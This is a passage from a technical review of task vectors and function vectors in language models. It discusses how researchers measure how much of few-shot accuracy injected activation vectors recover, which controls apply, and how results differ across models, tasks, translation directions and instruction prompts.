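- **Anywhere in a short continuation.** *Steerable but Not Decodable* accepts an answer that appears anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five. This catches correct answers that come after an article or a quotation mark, but it can also count accidental matches. In a similar test by Todd and colleagues, GPT-J read "If you ever travel to", a country and "you have to visit". It mentioned the capital within ten tokens 23.2% of the time with no vector.
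- **Permitted labels only.** Kwon and colleagues compare the probabilities of the permitted labels and ignore every other word. A model that would have carried on with the film review still gets a score, and with two labels it can get about half right by guessing. This raises zero-shot accuracy and removes most errors of answer form from the gap. $R$ then gives the vector no credit for making the model answer with a label in the first place.

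A search over injection settings can inflate the score. Wang and colleagues search over layers and strengths on the test prompts themselves and report the highest accuracy. *Steerable but Not Decodable* likewise reports the best result over every layer and at least eight strengths, or at least 256 settings in a 32-layer model. If 256 settings each had a true accuracy of 50% and each was tested on a fresh set of 80 items, the best would score about 66% by luck. The real bias is smaller, because all settings share the same test items and neighbouring layers behave alike. But zero-shot and few-shot accuracy are measured without such a search, so any bias raises only the vector's score.

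Choosing the layer on separate items, as Hendel and colleagues do, removes this bias, but it uses labelled examples beyond the demonstrations, and these can help. Kwon and colleagues normally choose the task vector's layer with 32 labelled examples. When they gave the method 256 labelled training queries, its average on LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 70.75% to 72.32%, which raises $R$ from 38% to 46%.

### Small gaps

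When the gap is small, minor differences in accuracy cause large differences in $R$, because the gap is its denominator. LLaMA 30B picks the first item of a list 96% of the time given only the query, 98% with a task vector and 100% with demonstrations. $R$ is therefore 50%, but with 50 test queries, one more correct answer with the task vector would raise it to 100%.

Kwon and colleagues report some more extreme results. Qwen-3-8B classifies one set of film reviews with 92.40% accuracy zero-shot and 93.28% few-shot. A function vector lowers accuracy by about two points, to 90.24%, but $R$ is −245% because the gap is only 0.88 points. Noise in few-shot accuracy also affects $R$. On a hate-speech dataset, LLaMA-2-7B gains 10.6 points from demonstrations on average, but its few-shot accuracy varies by about 9 points from one set of demonstrations to another, so the task vector's $R$ of 163%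 there could easily have been very different.

Averaging $R$ over tasks lets one such case dominate the average. Kwon and colleagues propose a method that computes a different vector for each query. For Qwen-3-8B, $R$ is 61% when computed from the method's average accuracy over the eight datasets, but −42% when computed for each dataset and then averaged, almost entirely because of the film reviews. Averaging the accuracies first and dividing once is safer, as is skipping the division when the gap is only a few points. Wessel similarly calls another ratio uninformative for a condition in which the intervention raised accuracy by only seven points.

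### Controls

A vector can raise accuracy without carrying the task. Four controls test for this, and each rules out a different explanation.

The *majority label* is the most common answer in the test set. If a vector makes the model give that answer every time, accuracy equals the label's share of the test items, which may be well above zero-shot accuracy. When Kwon and colleagues used a function vector to make LLaMA-2-13B label sentences as subjective or objective, it scored exactly 50.00% with each of five sets of demonstrations, which looks like the result of a constant answer. Todd and colleagues guard against a related problem by leaving out tasks on which the model can't beat the majority label even with ten demonstrations.

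*Shuffled labels* test whether the vector supplies more than the format and the kind of word that counts as an answer. Researchers can extract a vector from shuffled demonstrations and inject it in the same way, or measure accuracy with the shuffled demonstrations in the prompt. In GPT-J, shuffled demonstrations alone close 36% of the gap on the six word tasks, so a vector that closed a third of it might have supplied no information about the rule. The function vector closes 55%, which is clearly more, but the difference is smaller than a comparison with the bare query suggests.

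A *random vector of equal length* tests whether any disturbance of that size would help. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) adds vectors from a language model to a model that also reads images. For the control, it draws a random vector $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ from a normal distribution and rescales it to the length of the real vector $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{rand}} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\rVert}\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert$$

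A control test replaces the real vector with a random one and keeps the layer, strength and test the same. In one model, average accuracy was 66.6% with no vector, 66.4% with a random vector and 68.3% with the real one. The difference was much larger in Wessel's experiment, where accuracy was 0.5% with random vectors and 86% with the function vector.

Passing this control is necessary but not very impressive, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses. Even a vector that only made city names more likely would beat it. Todd and colleagues tested more directly whether function vectors work only by making certain words more likely. They applied the model's final matrix to a function vector to see which words it boosts, then built a new vector that boosts the same top 100 words to the same degree. For antonyms,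 the new vector got 4.8% right, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capital cities it got 58.1%, compared with 83.2%, so boosting likely answers could account for much of the effect on that task.

*Another task's vector* tests whether the effect is specific to the task. Any function vector might push a model towards short answers in a question-and-answer format, in which case a vector from the wrong task would also help. The best version of this test uses two tasks with the same inputs but different outputs, like the conflicting tasks of Hendel and colleagues. Wessel did this without any demonstrations in the prompt. Wessel gave Gemma two arbitrary words and inserted head outputs from other prompts. Gemma tended to repeat the first word when the outputs came from prompts whose third word matched the first, and the second word when they came from prompts whose third word matched the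 second. The prompt given to Gemma was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from the inserted activations.

### Comparing whole distributions

Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. If a model gives the right label a probability of 95% with demonstrations and 55% with a vector, its accuracy is the same, but the vector has reproduced only part of the effect. Accuracy is also a total over queries, so a vector that corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong appears to do nothing. A vector can even reach an $R$ of 100% when the model answers different queries correctly with it than with demonstrations.

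Kwon and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities themselves. Let $Z$ be the demonstrations, $P_{\text{icl}}$ the model's distribution over labels with $Z$ in the prompt, and $P_{\text{tv}}$ its distribution with the vector $f(Z)$ instead. Their measure is

$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sum_c P_{\text{icl}}(c \mid x, Z)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{icl}}(c \mid x, Z)}{P_{\text{tv}}(c \mid x, f(Z))}\right]$$

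The sum runs over the labels $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over queries. The bracketed quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is large when a label has high probability with demonstrations but very little with the vector. In the two-label example above, it is about 0.41. Computing $d_{\text{NTP}}$ doesn't require knowing the correct answers to the test queries, so researchers can use it when they have only unlabelled text.

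To check the measure, Kwon and colleagues applied four extraction methods to four datasets and two models, with 20 random sets of demonstrations each. Accuracy was higher where $d_{\text{NTP}}$ was lower, and most of the correlations were stronger than −0.6. Some correlation was to be expected because LLaMA-3.1-8B gets between 87% and 98% right on these datasets with demonstrations, so a vector that reproduces its few-shot predictions will usually be right too.

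The two measures can disagree when demonstrations work less well. On the next-letter task with GPT-J, the vector gave the right answer for queries that the model got wrong with demonstrations. This puts $R$ above 100%, whereas $d_{\text{NTP}}$ would count it as a departure from few-shot behaviour. So $d_{\text{NTP}}$ better measures how faithfully a vector imitates demonstrations, and $R$ better measures how useful the vector is.

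Kwon and colleagues also compute $d_{\text{NTP}}$ over the permitted labels only. They use the first token of longer labels and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Two runs can therefore match perfectly even if the labels together get 90% of the probability in one and 1% in the other. To detect that difference, researchers would have to compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

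## Results on single-word tasks

Task vectors close most of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy on most single-word tasks, at least in models from 2023. Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The zero-shot prompt contains only the query. Their code uses five demonstrations by default, according to a replication, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025).

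The table gives average accuracies in LLaMA 13B for groups of related tasks, along with the recovery fraction $R$, computed from the unrounded accuracies. The last column gives $R$ for the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B.

| Tasks | Bare query | Task vector | Demonstrations | $R$ | $R$, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (capital, continent, religion, native language) | 8% | 76% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
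| Word forms (plural, gerund, past tense) | 8% | 93% | 94% | 99% | 88% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% | 90% | 79% |
| Spanish and French into English | 27% | 65% | 80% | 72% | 84% |
| English into Spanish and French | 10% | 74% | 83% | 88% | 25% |
| Letters (next, previous, upper case, lower case) | 9% | 81% | 86% | 93% | 90% |
| Lists of letters (first item, last item) | 42% | 85% | 96% | 80% | 95% |

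The effect is clearest on facts and word forms, because the bare query barely indicates the task. On the task of naming a person's native language (Macron → French), Pythia 2.8B scores 0% from the bare query and GPT-J scores 2%. With a task vector, both reach 82%, the same as with demonstrations.

Some individual tasks have odd results that the averages don't show. On the next letter of the alphabet, $R$ is between 92% and 133% in GPT-J, LLaMA 13B, Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 12B. On the previous letter, it is between 45% and 81% in the same models. With demonstrations, these models also do much worse on the previous letter (42–50%) than on the next letter (76–94%). This may be because text presumably contains far fewer backward alphabets than forward ones.

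The results for picking the last item of a list are harder to explain. With the vector, Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 12B get 98% right, but Pythia 6.9B gets only 60%. All three get at least 98% with demonstrations, and EleutherAI trained them on the same data. A difference of 38 points is too large to be noise in a test of about 50 queries. One guess is that the best layer differs between tasks in the 6.9B model.

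### Translation into and out of English

The largest failure in these results is translation out of English in Pythia 2.8B. The model correctly translates 76% of English words into Spanish with demonstrations but only 26% with a task vector. From Spanish into English, it gets 82% with demonstrations and 76% with the vector. The vector closes 24% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy into Spanish and 92% into English, although the model translates about equally well both ways with demonstrations. French shows a similar pattern, with 27% out of English and 75% into it.

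Larger models don't all share this asymmetry. Here is $R$ for Spanish and French together, from the accuracies of Hendel and colleagues:

| Model | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 25% | 84% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51% | 87% |
| Pythia 12B | 66% | 83% |
| LLaMA 7B | 95% | 78% |
| LLaMA 13B | 88% | 72% |
| LLaMA 30B | 93% | 72% |

In the Pythia models, recovery when translating out of English rises steadily with model size, while recovery into English hardly changes. In the LLaMA models, the gap between the two directions is reversed and smaller. Each figure is based on about 100 test words, so any one of the three LLaMA gaps could be partly due to chance, but all three have the same sign. Size can't fully explain the results, since LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B are about equally large but their recovery out of English differs by 44 points.

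The two directions also use different words, because Hendel and colleagues translate the most frequent words of each source language. They also keep only single-token answers, and which words are single tokens depends on the model's vocabulary. Either choice could shift the results, though probably not by 50 points.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports that task vectors again do better when translating out of English than into it. A task vector gets 84% on English to French, compared with 83% for demonstrations, but only 70% on French to English, compared with 82%. The same pattern holds for Spanish and Italian. Changing verb forms also works better in one direction. The vector and demonstrations both get 82% on turning "go" into "gone", but on turning "gone" back into "go", the vector gets 65% and demonstrations get 94%.

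Function vectors usually work less well for translation out of English than into it. Da Silva and colleagues tested both directions with French, Spanish, German and Italian, and found that many models respond poorly to vectors for translating out of English. Their function vector tests used the same word pairs in both directions, so the asymmetry doesn't come from different words. Two to 32 attention heads are enough for most tasks, but translation out of English improves with 64 or 128. The choice of output language may depend on more heads, or on heads that don't rank highly when researchers look for those that matter on every task. Neither possibility would explain the Pythia result, because a task vector copies the whole state and involves no selection of heads.

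One possible explanation is that English dominates the training text. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracks a multilingual model during training and finds that word translation into English becomes much more accurate than translation out of it, even with demonstrations in the prompt. The paper's suspected cause is the share of English in the training data. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) adds vectors that change the language a model writes in, and measures the share of tested settings that work without ruining the text. Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language that involved English. In one Qwen model, the share was 83% from Chinese into English and 7% from English into Chinese.

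Both findings are consistent with the Pythia results but not the LLaMA results. They also don't bear directly on $R$, because a model can write Spanish without translating the right word, and $R$ already accounts for lower few-shot accuracy in the harder direction. Testing the explanation would require varying the share of English in the training data and measuring $R$ in both translation directions, which none of these papers does.

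### Function vectors on forty tasks

Todd and colleagues found larger differences between tasks. On their six main tasks, the function vector raises average accuracy on bare queries from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, from 6.7% to 57.1% in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. On their filtered test queries, $R$ is 55%, 54% and 82%, respectively. On 34 further tasks, such as matching products to companies or picking the fruit from a list of animals, GPT-J reaches 46.1% and Llama 2 70B 74.2%.

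GPT-NeoX is more than three times the size of GPT-J but does no better. Both were trained on fewer than 500 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama 2, so Llama 2 70B's advantage could come from its size, its longer training or another difference.

The next table gives the GPT-J results by task. It also includes results for ordinary sentences, such as *When I think of the word "x", it usually means*, where Todd and colleagues kept adding the vector as the model generated text. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared within five tokens, or ten for capital cities. The ranges cover five sentences per task, or three for capital cities.

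| Task | Bare query, with vector | Sentences, no vector | Sentences, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 83.2% | 4–23% | 57–72% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 4–13% | 76–98% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 0–3% | 46–68% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 0–0.3% | 36–83% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 0–0.3% | 19–51% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 0–1% | 16–67% |

(The bare-query column averages 52%, a little below the 57.5% from the main experiment.)

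GPT-J gets every one of these verbs right with ten demonstrations, so the function vector's low score for past tense doesn't show that the model is unable to form them. A vector can also score higher on past tenses in this model, since Hendel and colleagues got 76% with a task vector, compared with 96% with demonstrations. The function vector itself does much better in ordinary sentences, with between 49% and 67% in four of the five, where the scoring is more lenient and the vector acts on several tokens rather than one. With a bare query, the model must produce the verb immediately, and any other first token is an error. Todd and colleagues don't report how often the right verb came second or third.

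For most tasks, accuracy was lowest on the sentence *When I think of x, I usually*. A verb would normally come next, so the answer tends to appear later in the output. With a vector for translating into Spanish, GPT-J continued "When I think of shoes, I usually" with "pense sobre zapatos". This includes the translation, but a longer lead-in would push it past the five-token limit. Accuracy with the French vector was 19% on this sentence and above 41% on the others.

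The translation vectors also affect more than one word. After calling "link" a synonym for "lien", GPT-J continued in French, and Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector holds more than the task in the demonstrations. But they added the vector at every new token, so it's unclear how long the effect of a single injection would last. With the capital-city vector, GPT-J recommended visiting Rome, which is a capital, but then falsely described it as the largest city in the world.

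The function vector had little effect in GPT-J on four other tasks: giving synonyms, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, naming the sport an athlete plays and putting the first letter of a word in lower case. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J did better on all four than it would have by always giving the most common label.

The lower-case result is surprising given the 70.5% for capitalising, which uses the same list of words in the other direction. On single letters, GPT-J with the task vector of Hendel and colleagues likewise scored 94% for upper case but only 46% for lower case. Pythia 2.8B scored 100% in both directions with a task vector, so this asymmetry, like the one in translation, depends on the model.

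### Thirty-six models

The 2023 papers together tested about ten models, mostly from the GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Da Silva and colleagues repeated both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and eight directions of translation. For each model and task, they compared the best accuracy with a vector to the accuracy with five demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector retained at least a given share of few-shot accuracy.

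| Method | 50% retained | 75% retained | 90% retained | 100% retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These results are much weaker than those of Hendel and colleagues. In LLaMA 13B, their task vector retained at least 75% of few-shot accuracy on 17 of 18 tasks, and at least 90% on ten. Da Silva and colleagues reached 75% in only 54% of cases, despite several choices that favour the vector. They tried every layer and kept the best. For function vectors they also tried eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. In a model with 32 layers, this gives about 2,000 combinations. They picked the best one by its score on the 50 test words and reported that same score. The table also reports the share of accuracy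 retained rather than $R$, which would be lower still.

The choice of tasks, by contrast, probably lowered the percentages. Eight of the 11 tasks are translations, and four of those are from English into another language, where function vectors tend to do worst. The study has no letter tasks and few factual tasks. A more varied set still wouldn't have removed the differences between models on the same task.

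Those differences follow few clear patterns. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters in which Da Silva and colleagues tested them, so their failures were mostly in smaller models. Function vectors did poorly even in some of the largest models, especially Gemma 2 27B. Instruction tuning and similar post-training improved the results of function vectors on average, particularly where the original model had done poorly, but made those of task vectors worse. If post-training had only changed how good the models were at word tasks, one would expect the results of both methods to change in the same direction.

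The assumption that a few heads carry the task also fails in some models. In GPT-J, a vector summed from just 2 of the 448 heads nearly matches the best result on capital cities. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the capital-city vector has no effect until it includes 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it continues to improve up to 512, half the heads in the model. Ranking the heads is therefore little help in identifying a small group that matters in this model.

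Many of the failures with default settings occurred because the function vector was added at the wrong strength. The default adds the vector once, at its natural length. With the best strength and number of heads, the proportion of pairs that retained 90% of few-shot accuracy rose from 20% to 52%. A poor result at one setting is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable vector for a task.

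### Gemma 3 and Qwen3

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of vector on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The function vectors had no useful effect on zero-shot prompts, even though the researchers had adapted the method to give it a better chance, choosing heads separately for each task (16 to 80, depending on the model) and searching for the best layer. The same procedure worked on Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

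Task vectors did work on Gemma 3. Li and colleagues tested 14 simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, English-to-French translation and picking an item from a list. Overwriting the state at one position with a task vector recovered most of the few-shot accuracy on 12 of them. On the other two, both counting tasks, vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of it. The state at one position in Gemma 3 therefore holds enough information to start most of these tasks, so function vectors fail on this model because of the method.

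Li and colleagues suspect that a vector added at its natural length may be too small to matter in Gemma 3, because the residual stream grows larger in later layers and the model's normalisation differs from that of other models. Overwriting avoids this problem. Results from Gemma 2 partly support the explanation, since Wessel's function vector for Gemma 2 2B worked at a strength of 25. But the poor results for Gemma 2 27B came from a search that included strengths up to 64, so something else must be wrong in that model too. Li and colleagues report no test with stronger vectors on Gemma 3 and say the matter needs more investigation.

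In Qwen3, task vectors from 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy on English-to-French translation at every model size, a problem that did not occur in Gemma 3. Only an exact match with one reference translation counted as correct, but the same rule applied when the prompt contained demonstrations. Task vectors also failed in Qwen3 on picking the first of five words, which most models can do with hardly any help.

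Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations used to make the vector, from none to 32. On the 12 tasks that worked in Gemma 3, more demonstrations made better vectors. Accuracy with demonstrations in the prompt rose at about the same rate, so the ratio of vector accuracy to few-shot accuracy stayed fairly stable. On the counting tasks, extra demonstrations improved the model's answers but not the vectors.

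### What goes with high recovery

Vectors tend to work better on tasks that the model does well with demonstrations. In LLaMA 13B, demonstrations give at least 96% accuracy on five tasks, and $R$ is at least 94% on each of them. On the two tasks where demonstrations give less than 75% (previous letter and French to English), $R$ is 64% and 62%. Since $R$ already adjusts for few-shot accuracy, the lower accuracy with demonstrations doesn't by itself explain the lower $R$. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports a related correlation between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with a vector, using prompts that name the task.

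High few-shot accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy with a vector. Few-shot accuracy is 100% on all six of Todd and colleagues' main tasks, but GPT-J's accuracy with the function vector ranges from 19.7% to 83.2%. With demonstrations, Pythia 2.8B translates English to Spanish nearly as well as Spanish to English, but its accuracy with vectors differs greatly between the two.

A small set of possible answers doesn't ensure that a vector works well, though it could let the vector raise the probability of all of them at once. Capital cities, the best of the six tasks in GPT-J, fits the idea that a small set helps, but the task of naming an athlete's sport does not. Adding that task's vector to a bare query did little for accuracy, even though the vector contains the right kind of answer. When Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's final matrix to it, the top words were "basketball", "football",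 "soccer", "baseball" and "tennis". A correct answer also depends on matching the sport to the athlete, which may require more from the demonstrations than a list of sports. The sentiment vector gives a similar result, with "positive" and "negative" at the top.

The vector's lower accuracy on synonyms may be due to the scoring. Most words have several synonyms, but the dataset accepts only one. Demonstrations might lead the model to the accepted word, while the vector leads it to another that is just as good. Antonyms have the same problem to a lesser degree. Nobody seems to have checked the rejected answers by hand.

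The differences between models are even less well understood. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, type of attention, activation function and context length, and found no pattern that explained the differences. They suggest that the amount and quality of training data, or a second stage of pretraining on better text, may matter. They tested the second-stage idea on successive versions of one model, OLMo, and found no difference, but that test used a separate method for improving factual answers, not function vectors or task vectors.

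Models from different families differ in size, training data, normalisation and post-training all at once, so comparing them doesn't show which of these explains the results. But the Pythia models share their training data and differ mainly in size. They suggest that size helps with translation out of English, though their results on finding the last item of a list show that it doesn't help on every task. Testing the other explanations would require similar sets of models that differ only in training data, normalisation or post-training.

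## When the prompt already names the task

A bare query doesn't indicate the task, so a vector that raises accuracy may only be making up for a missing instruction, such as "Find the antonym", that could raise it too. If an instruction alone brings accuracy up to the few-shot level, then recovery fractions from bare queries mostly measure how well a vector replaces an instruction. If accuracy is still below the few-shot level after the prompt names the task, a vector that closes the gap must be helping in some other way.

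### What an instruction does on its own

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues compared instructions with demonstrations on 50 short tasks, most of them from Todd and colleagues. They used 12 models with one to eight billion parameters. To get the instructions, they showed demonstrations of each task to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and asked it to write prompts that would help a smaller model. This produced up to 400 instructions per task, from which they kept the five that worked best for each model on a training set.

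The table shows average accuracy for seven of the models. The instruction column is the mean over the five instructions, and the last column is the instruction's gain over the bare query as a share of the gain from ten demonstrations.

| Model | Bare query | Instruction | Ten demonstrations | Gap closed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13% | 58% | 74% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 7% | 77% | 80% | 96% |
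| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 77% | 82% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 85% | 101% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 11% | 83% | 79% | 106% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17% | 82% | 73% | 117% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 15% | 84% | 77% | 110% |

In all but the oldest base model, an instruction closes more than 90% of the gap. In the newer instruction-tuned models, it works at least as well as ten demonstrations. With the best instruction for each task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reaches 89% accuracy. So on these tasks, nearly all of the gap comes from not telling the model what the task is.

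Two choices by Davidson and colleagues favour the instructions. They used labelled examples to pick the best of several hundred instructions, so a user's first attempt would probably do worse. They also left out six classification tasks because the generated instructions often failed to specify the form of the answer, whereas demonstrations show it clearly. The result therefore applies to tasks where a short description makes the expected answer fairly obvious.

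### Vectors taken from instructions

Davidson and colleagues then made function vectors from the instructions. To rank the attention heads, they used prompts with uninformative text instead of shuffled demonstrations. This text was a string of tokens sampled from the model, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They used the top 20 heads and injected the vector at the usual layer, about a third of the way up the model.

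In the best models, these vectors bring accuracy on bare queries above 50%. In the instruction-tuned models with at least three billion parameters, an accuracy of 50% closes 55% to 59% of the gap between bare queries and ten demonstrations, while the written instructions close 96% to 110% of it. The vector therefore has a little over half the effect of the instructions it was extracted from. Some of the shortfall is due to the method, since Pham and colleagues got higher scores from instruction vectors by changing which heads they used and how they injected the vector.

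Instruction vectors work much better when they come from instruction-tuned models. Davidson and colleagues compared the versions of OLMo 2 released after each stage of post-training and found that the vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. The final reinforcement-learning stage made little difference. The OLMo 2 base model follows written instructions with 82% accuracy, so a weak vector doesn't mean that the model can't follow the instruction.

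A vector from an instruction-tuned model can also work in its base version. In three base models, these vectors raised accuracy nearly to the level they reached in the instruction-tuned versions. In the Llama 3.2 models, they had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Where this worked, the base model's later layers could already use the vector, even though the base model produced a worse one from the instruction.

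### Do instructions and demonstrations produce the same vector?

Davidson and colleagues added an instruction vector and a demonstration vector at the same layer, and accuracy was higher than with either alone in three of their four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where a third of the way up the model seems to be a poor place to inject vectors. The gains in the other three suggest that the two kinds of prompt do not produce the same internal representation of the task, since adding a second vector should then supply no new information.

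However, adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger. In some models, adding the same vector twice as a control worked about as well as adding one of each kind. Combining the two kinds had a clearer advantage at the best layer for each model. This is moderate evidence that the vectors carry different information, but some of the gain clearly comes from strength alone.

The heads are better evidence of a difference. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, seven are shared in the Llama 3.2 3B models and only four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Both overlaps are well above chance, since two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average in models of this size. In these four models, the average effect of the top 20 heads is also about two to five times as large with demonstrations as with instructions, which suggests that information from an instruction is spread over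 more heads.

Davidson and colleagues also mixed the two procedures, choosing heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other. All the mixed vectors did worse than the matched ones. Choosing heads with instructions and averaging their outputs over demonstrations usually worked better than the reverse, so the heads that process instructions seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations too.

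Instruction vectors do poorly on shuffled demonstrations partly because of how the heads were selected. The demonstration vector consists of the heads that best restored accuracy on exactly that kind of prompt. Instruction vectors have no equivalent advantage on bare queries, because researchers choose their heads on prompts that contain unrelated text, which bare queries lack. The comparison on shuffled prompts is therefore weak evidence of which vector represents the task better.

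The overlap is much larger when heads are chosen differently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, applied the model's final matrix to each head's output to find heads that produce words describing the task. On antonym prompts, for example, some heads produce "opposite" and "reverse". On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the same for instructions and demonstrations.

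The two results are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues select heads by their effect on the answer and Yang and colleagues select them by the words their output resembles. A head's output can resemble words for the task without having much effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues tested the effect by inserting the heads' average outputs into prompts that contained only the input. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations worked about equally well, whereas outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not. But they recovered from 10% to 90% of task performance depending on the task, so on some tasks most of the relevant information must lie elsewhere.

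The same heads may explain why some prompts fail even though they name the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms varied by up to a factor of four between prompts that asked for the same thing. Prompts that led to correct answers activated these heads more strongly, and Yang and colleagues corrected some of the wrong answers by amplifying the heads in failed prompts. A prompt can therefore name the task but activate these heads only weakly, and a vector could help by strengthening that signal.

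### Adding a vector to a prompt that names the task

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf tested this situation on 12 tasks, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task has eight prompt templates, which include sentences ("The opposite of {X} is"), code-like expressions ("antonym({X}) ="), questions ("What is the antonym of {X}?") and formal descriptions ("Antonym relation: {X} maps to"). Some templates are less explicit, such as "Yesterday I {X}, so I" for the past-tense task.

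The vectors are mean differences between 15 prompts with five demonstrations each and the same inputs without demonstrations. Nadaf used the same template for both sets, so the subtraction should remove much of the task information in the template and leave roughly what the demonstrations add.

The vectors raised average accuracy across tasks by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. The next table compares the vectors with five demonstrations, using the accuracies in Nadaf's appendix. The first three columns of figures are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the others give the recovery fraction $R$. A dash means that demonstrations raised accuracy by less than ten points or lowered it.

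| Task | Task named | With vector | Five demonstrations | $R$, Llama Instruct | $R$, Llama base | $R$, Gemma base | $R$, Gemma Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 43% | 94% | 96% | 97% | 85% | 88% | 96% |
| Plural | 51% | 98% | 89% | 124% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Antonym | 56% | 87% | 86% | 103% | 93% | – | – |
| English to Spanish | 64% | 88% | 85% | 115% | 91% | 74% | 77% |
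| Capital city | 14% | 92% | 86% | 108% | 77% | 88% | 96% |
| Hypernym (dog → animal) | 8% | 41% | 37% | 114% | – | 97% | 102% |
| Synonym | 22% | 63% | 51% | 140% | 41% | 87% | 138% |
| Upper case | 23% | 73% | 94% | 70% | 43% | 70% | 78% |
| Colour of an object | 9% | 72% | 50% | 154% | 71% | – | 396% |
| First letter of a word | 27% | 78% | 38% | 461% | – | – | – |
| Reverse a word | 5% | 19% | 47% | 32% | – | 19% | – |

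(The twelfth task, rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment, is missing because five demonstrations never took any model above 5%.)

Computed from average accuracies over all 12 tasks, $R$ is 74% in the Llama base model and above 100% in the other five, reaching 197% in Mistral Instruct. The values above 100% mostly reflect poor few-shot scores rather than an advantage of vectors over demonstrations. With five demonstrations, the two Mistral models name only 18% and 10% of capital cities, compared with 100% for both Gemma models. A seven-billion-parameter model can presumably name more capitals than that, so the prompt format or the scoring may be lowering the Mistral scores.

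The comparison is more informative when limited to tasks where demonstrations give at least 80% accuracy. On those, $R$ is 73% in the Llama base model, 99% in Llama Instruct, 85% in the Gemma base model and 92% in Gemma Instruct. Only two tasks reach that level in the Mistral models, which is too few for a useful average.

Even these values are probably too high, because Nadaf reports results for the layer and strength that worked best for each template, measured on 50 test prompts. Picking the best setting can't plausibly explain gains of 40 or 50 points, but it could explain the few points by which a vector beats demonstrations on antonyms or capital cities.

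The vector is most accurate on past tense and plural, at 82–98% and 85–100% across the six models. Before running the experiment, Nadaf predicted much lower scores for both and almost complete failure at converting words to upper case. The vector reached 41–87% on upper case in the Llama and Gemma models, but stayed below 10% in Mistral. It was weak at reversing words in every model, at 3–39%. Accuracy on that task is also low with demonstrations, but in Llama Instruct they raise it by 42 points, while the vector raises it by only 14.

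Accuracy varies most between models on the hypernym task. With the vector, it is 8.5% in the Llama base model and 90.2% in the Gemma base model. Five demonstrations give almost the same accuracy, 9% and 92% respectively, so the gap comes from how the models respond to this task and its scoring, not from a failure of the vector in Llama.

### Why a gap remains after naming the task

Naming the task helps much more in Davidson and colleagues' study than in Nadaf's. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets 85% with Davidson and colleagues' instructions, but only 27% on average with Nadaf's templates. Nadaf includes some harder tasks, but that can't explain why the model gets only 14% on capital cities when the prompt asks for the capital.

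One likely reason is the form of the answer. Davidson and colleagues put the query after "Q:" and end the prompt with "A:", which encourages an immediate answer. They also choose instructions that work well in this format. Nadaf's templates end in various ways, and the model usually has five tokens to give the answer. If it replies to "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is Paris", the first five words use up the limit and the answer counts as wrong. A base model could also continue "The capital of France is" with a description of the city.

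A vector taken from prompts with demonstrations could correct this by making the model give the answer straight away. That would make the model more useful, but it wouldn't show that the model needed more information about the task. Nadaf doesn't sort the zero-shot errors by type, so the share due to answer form is unknown. Adding an instruction such as "Reply with one word" would be a simple way to test this.

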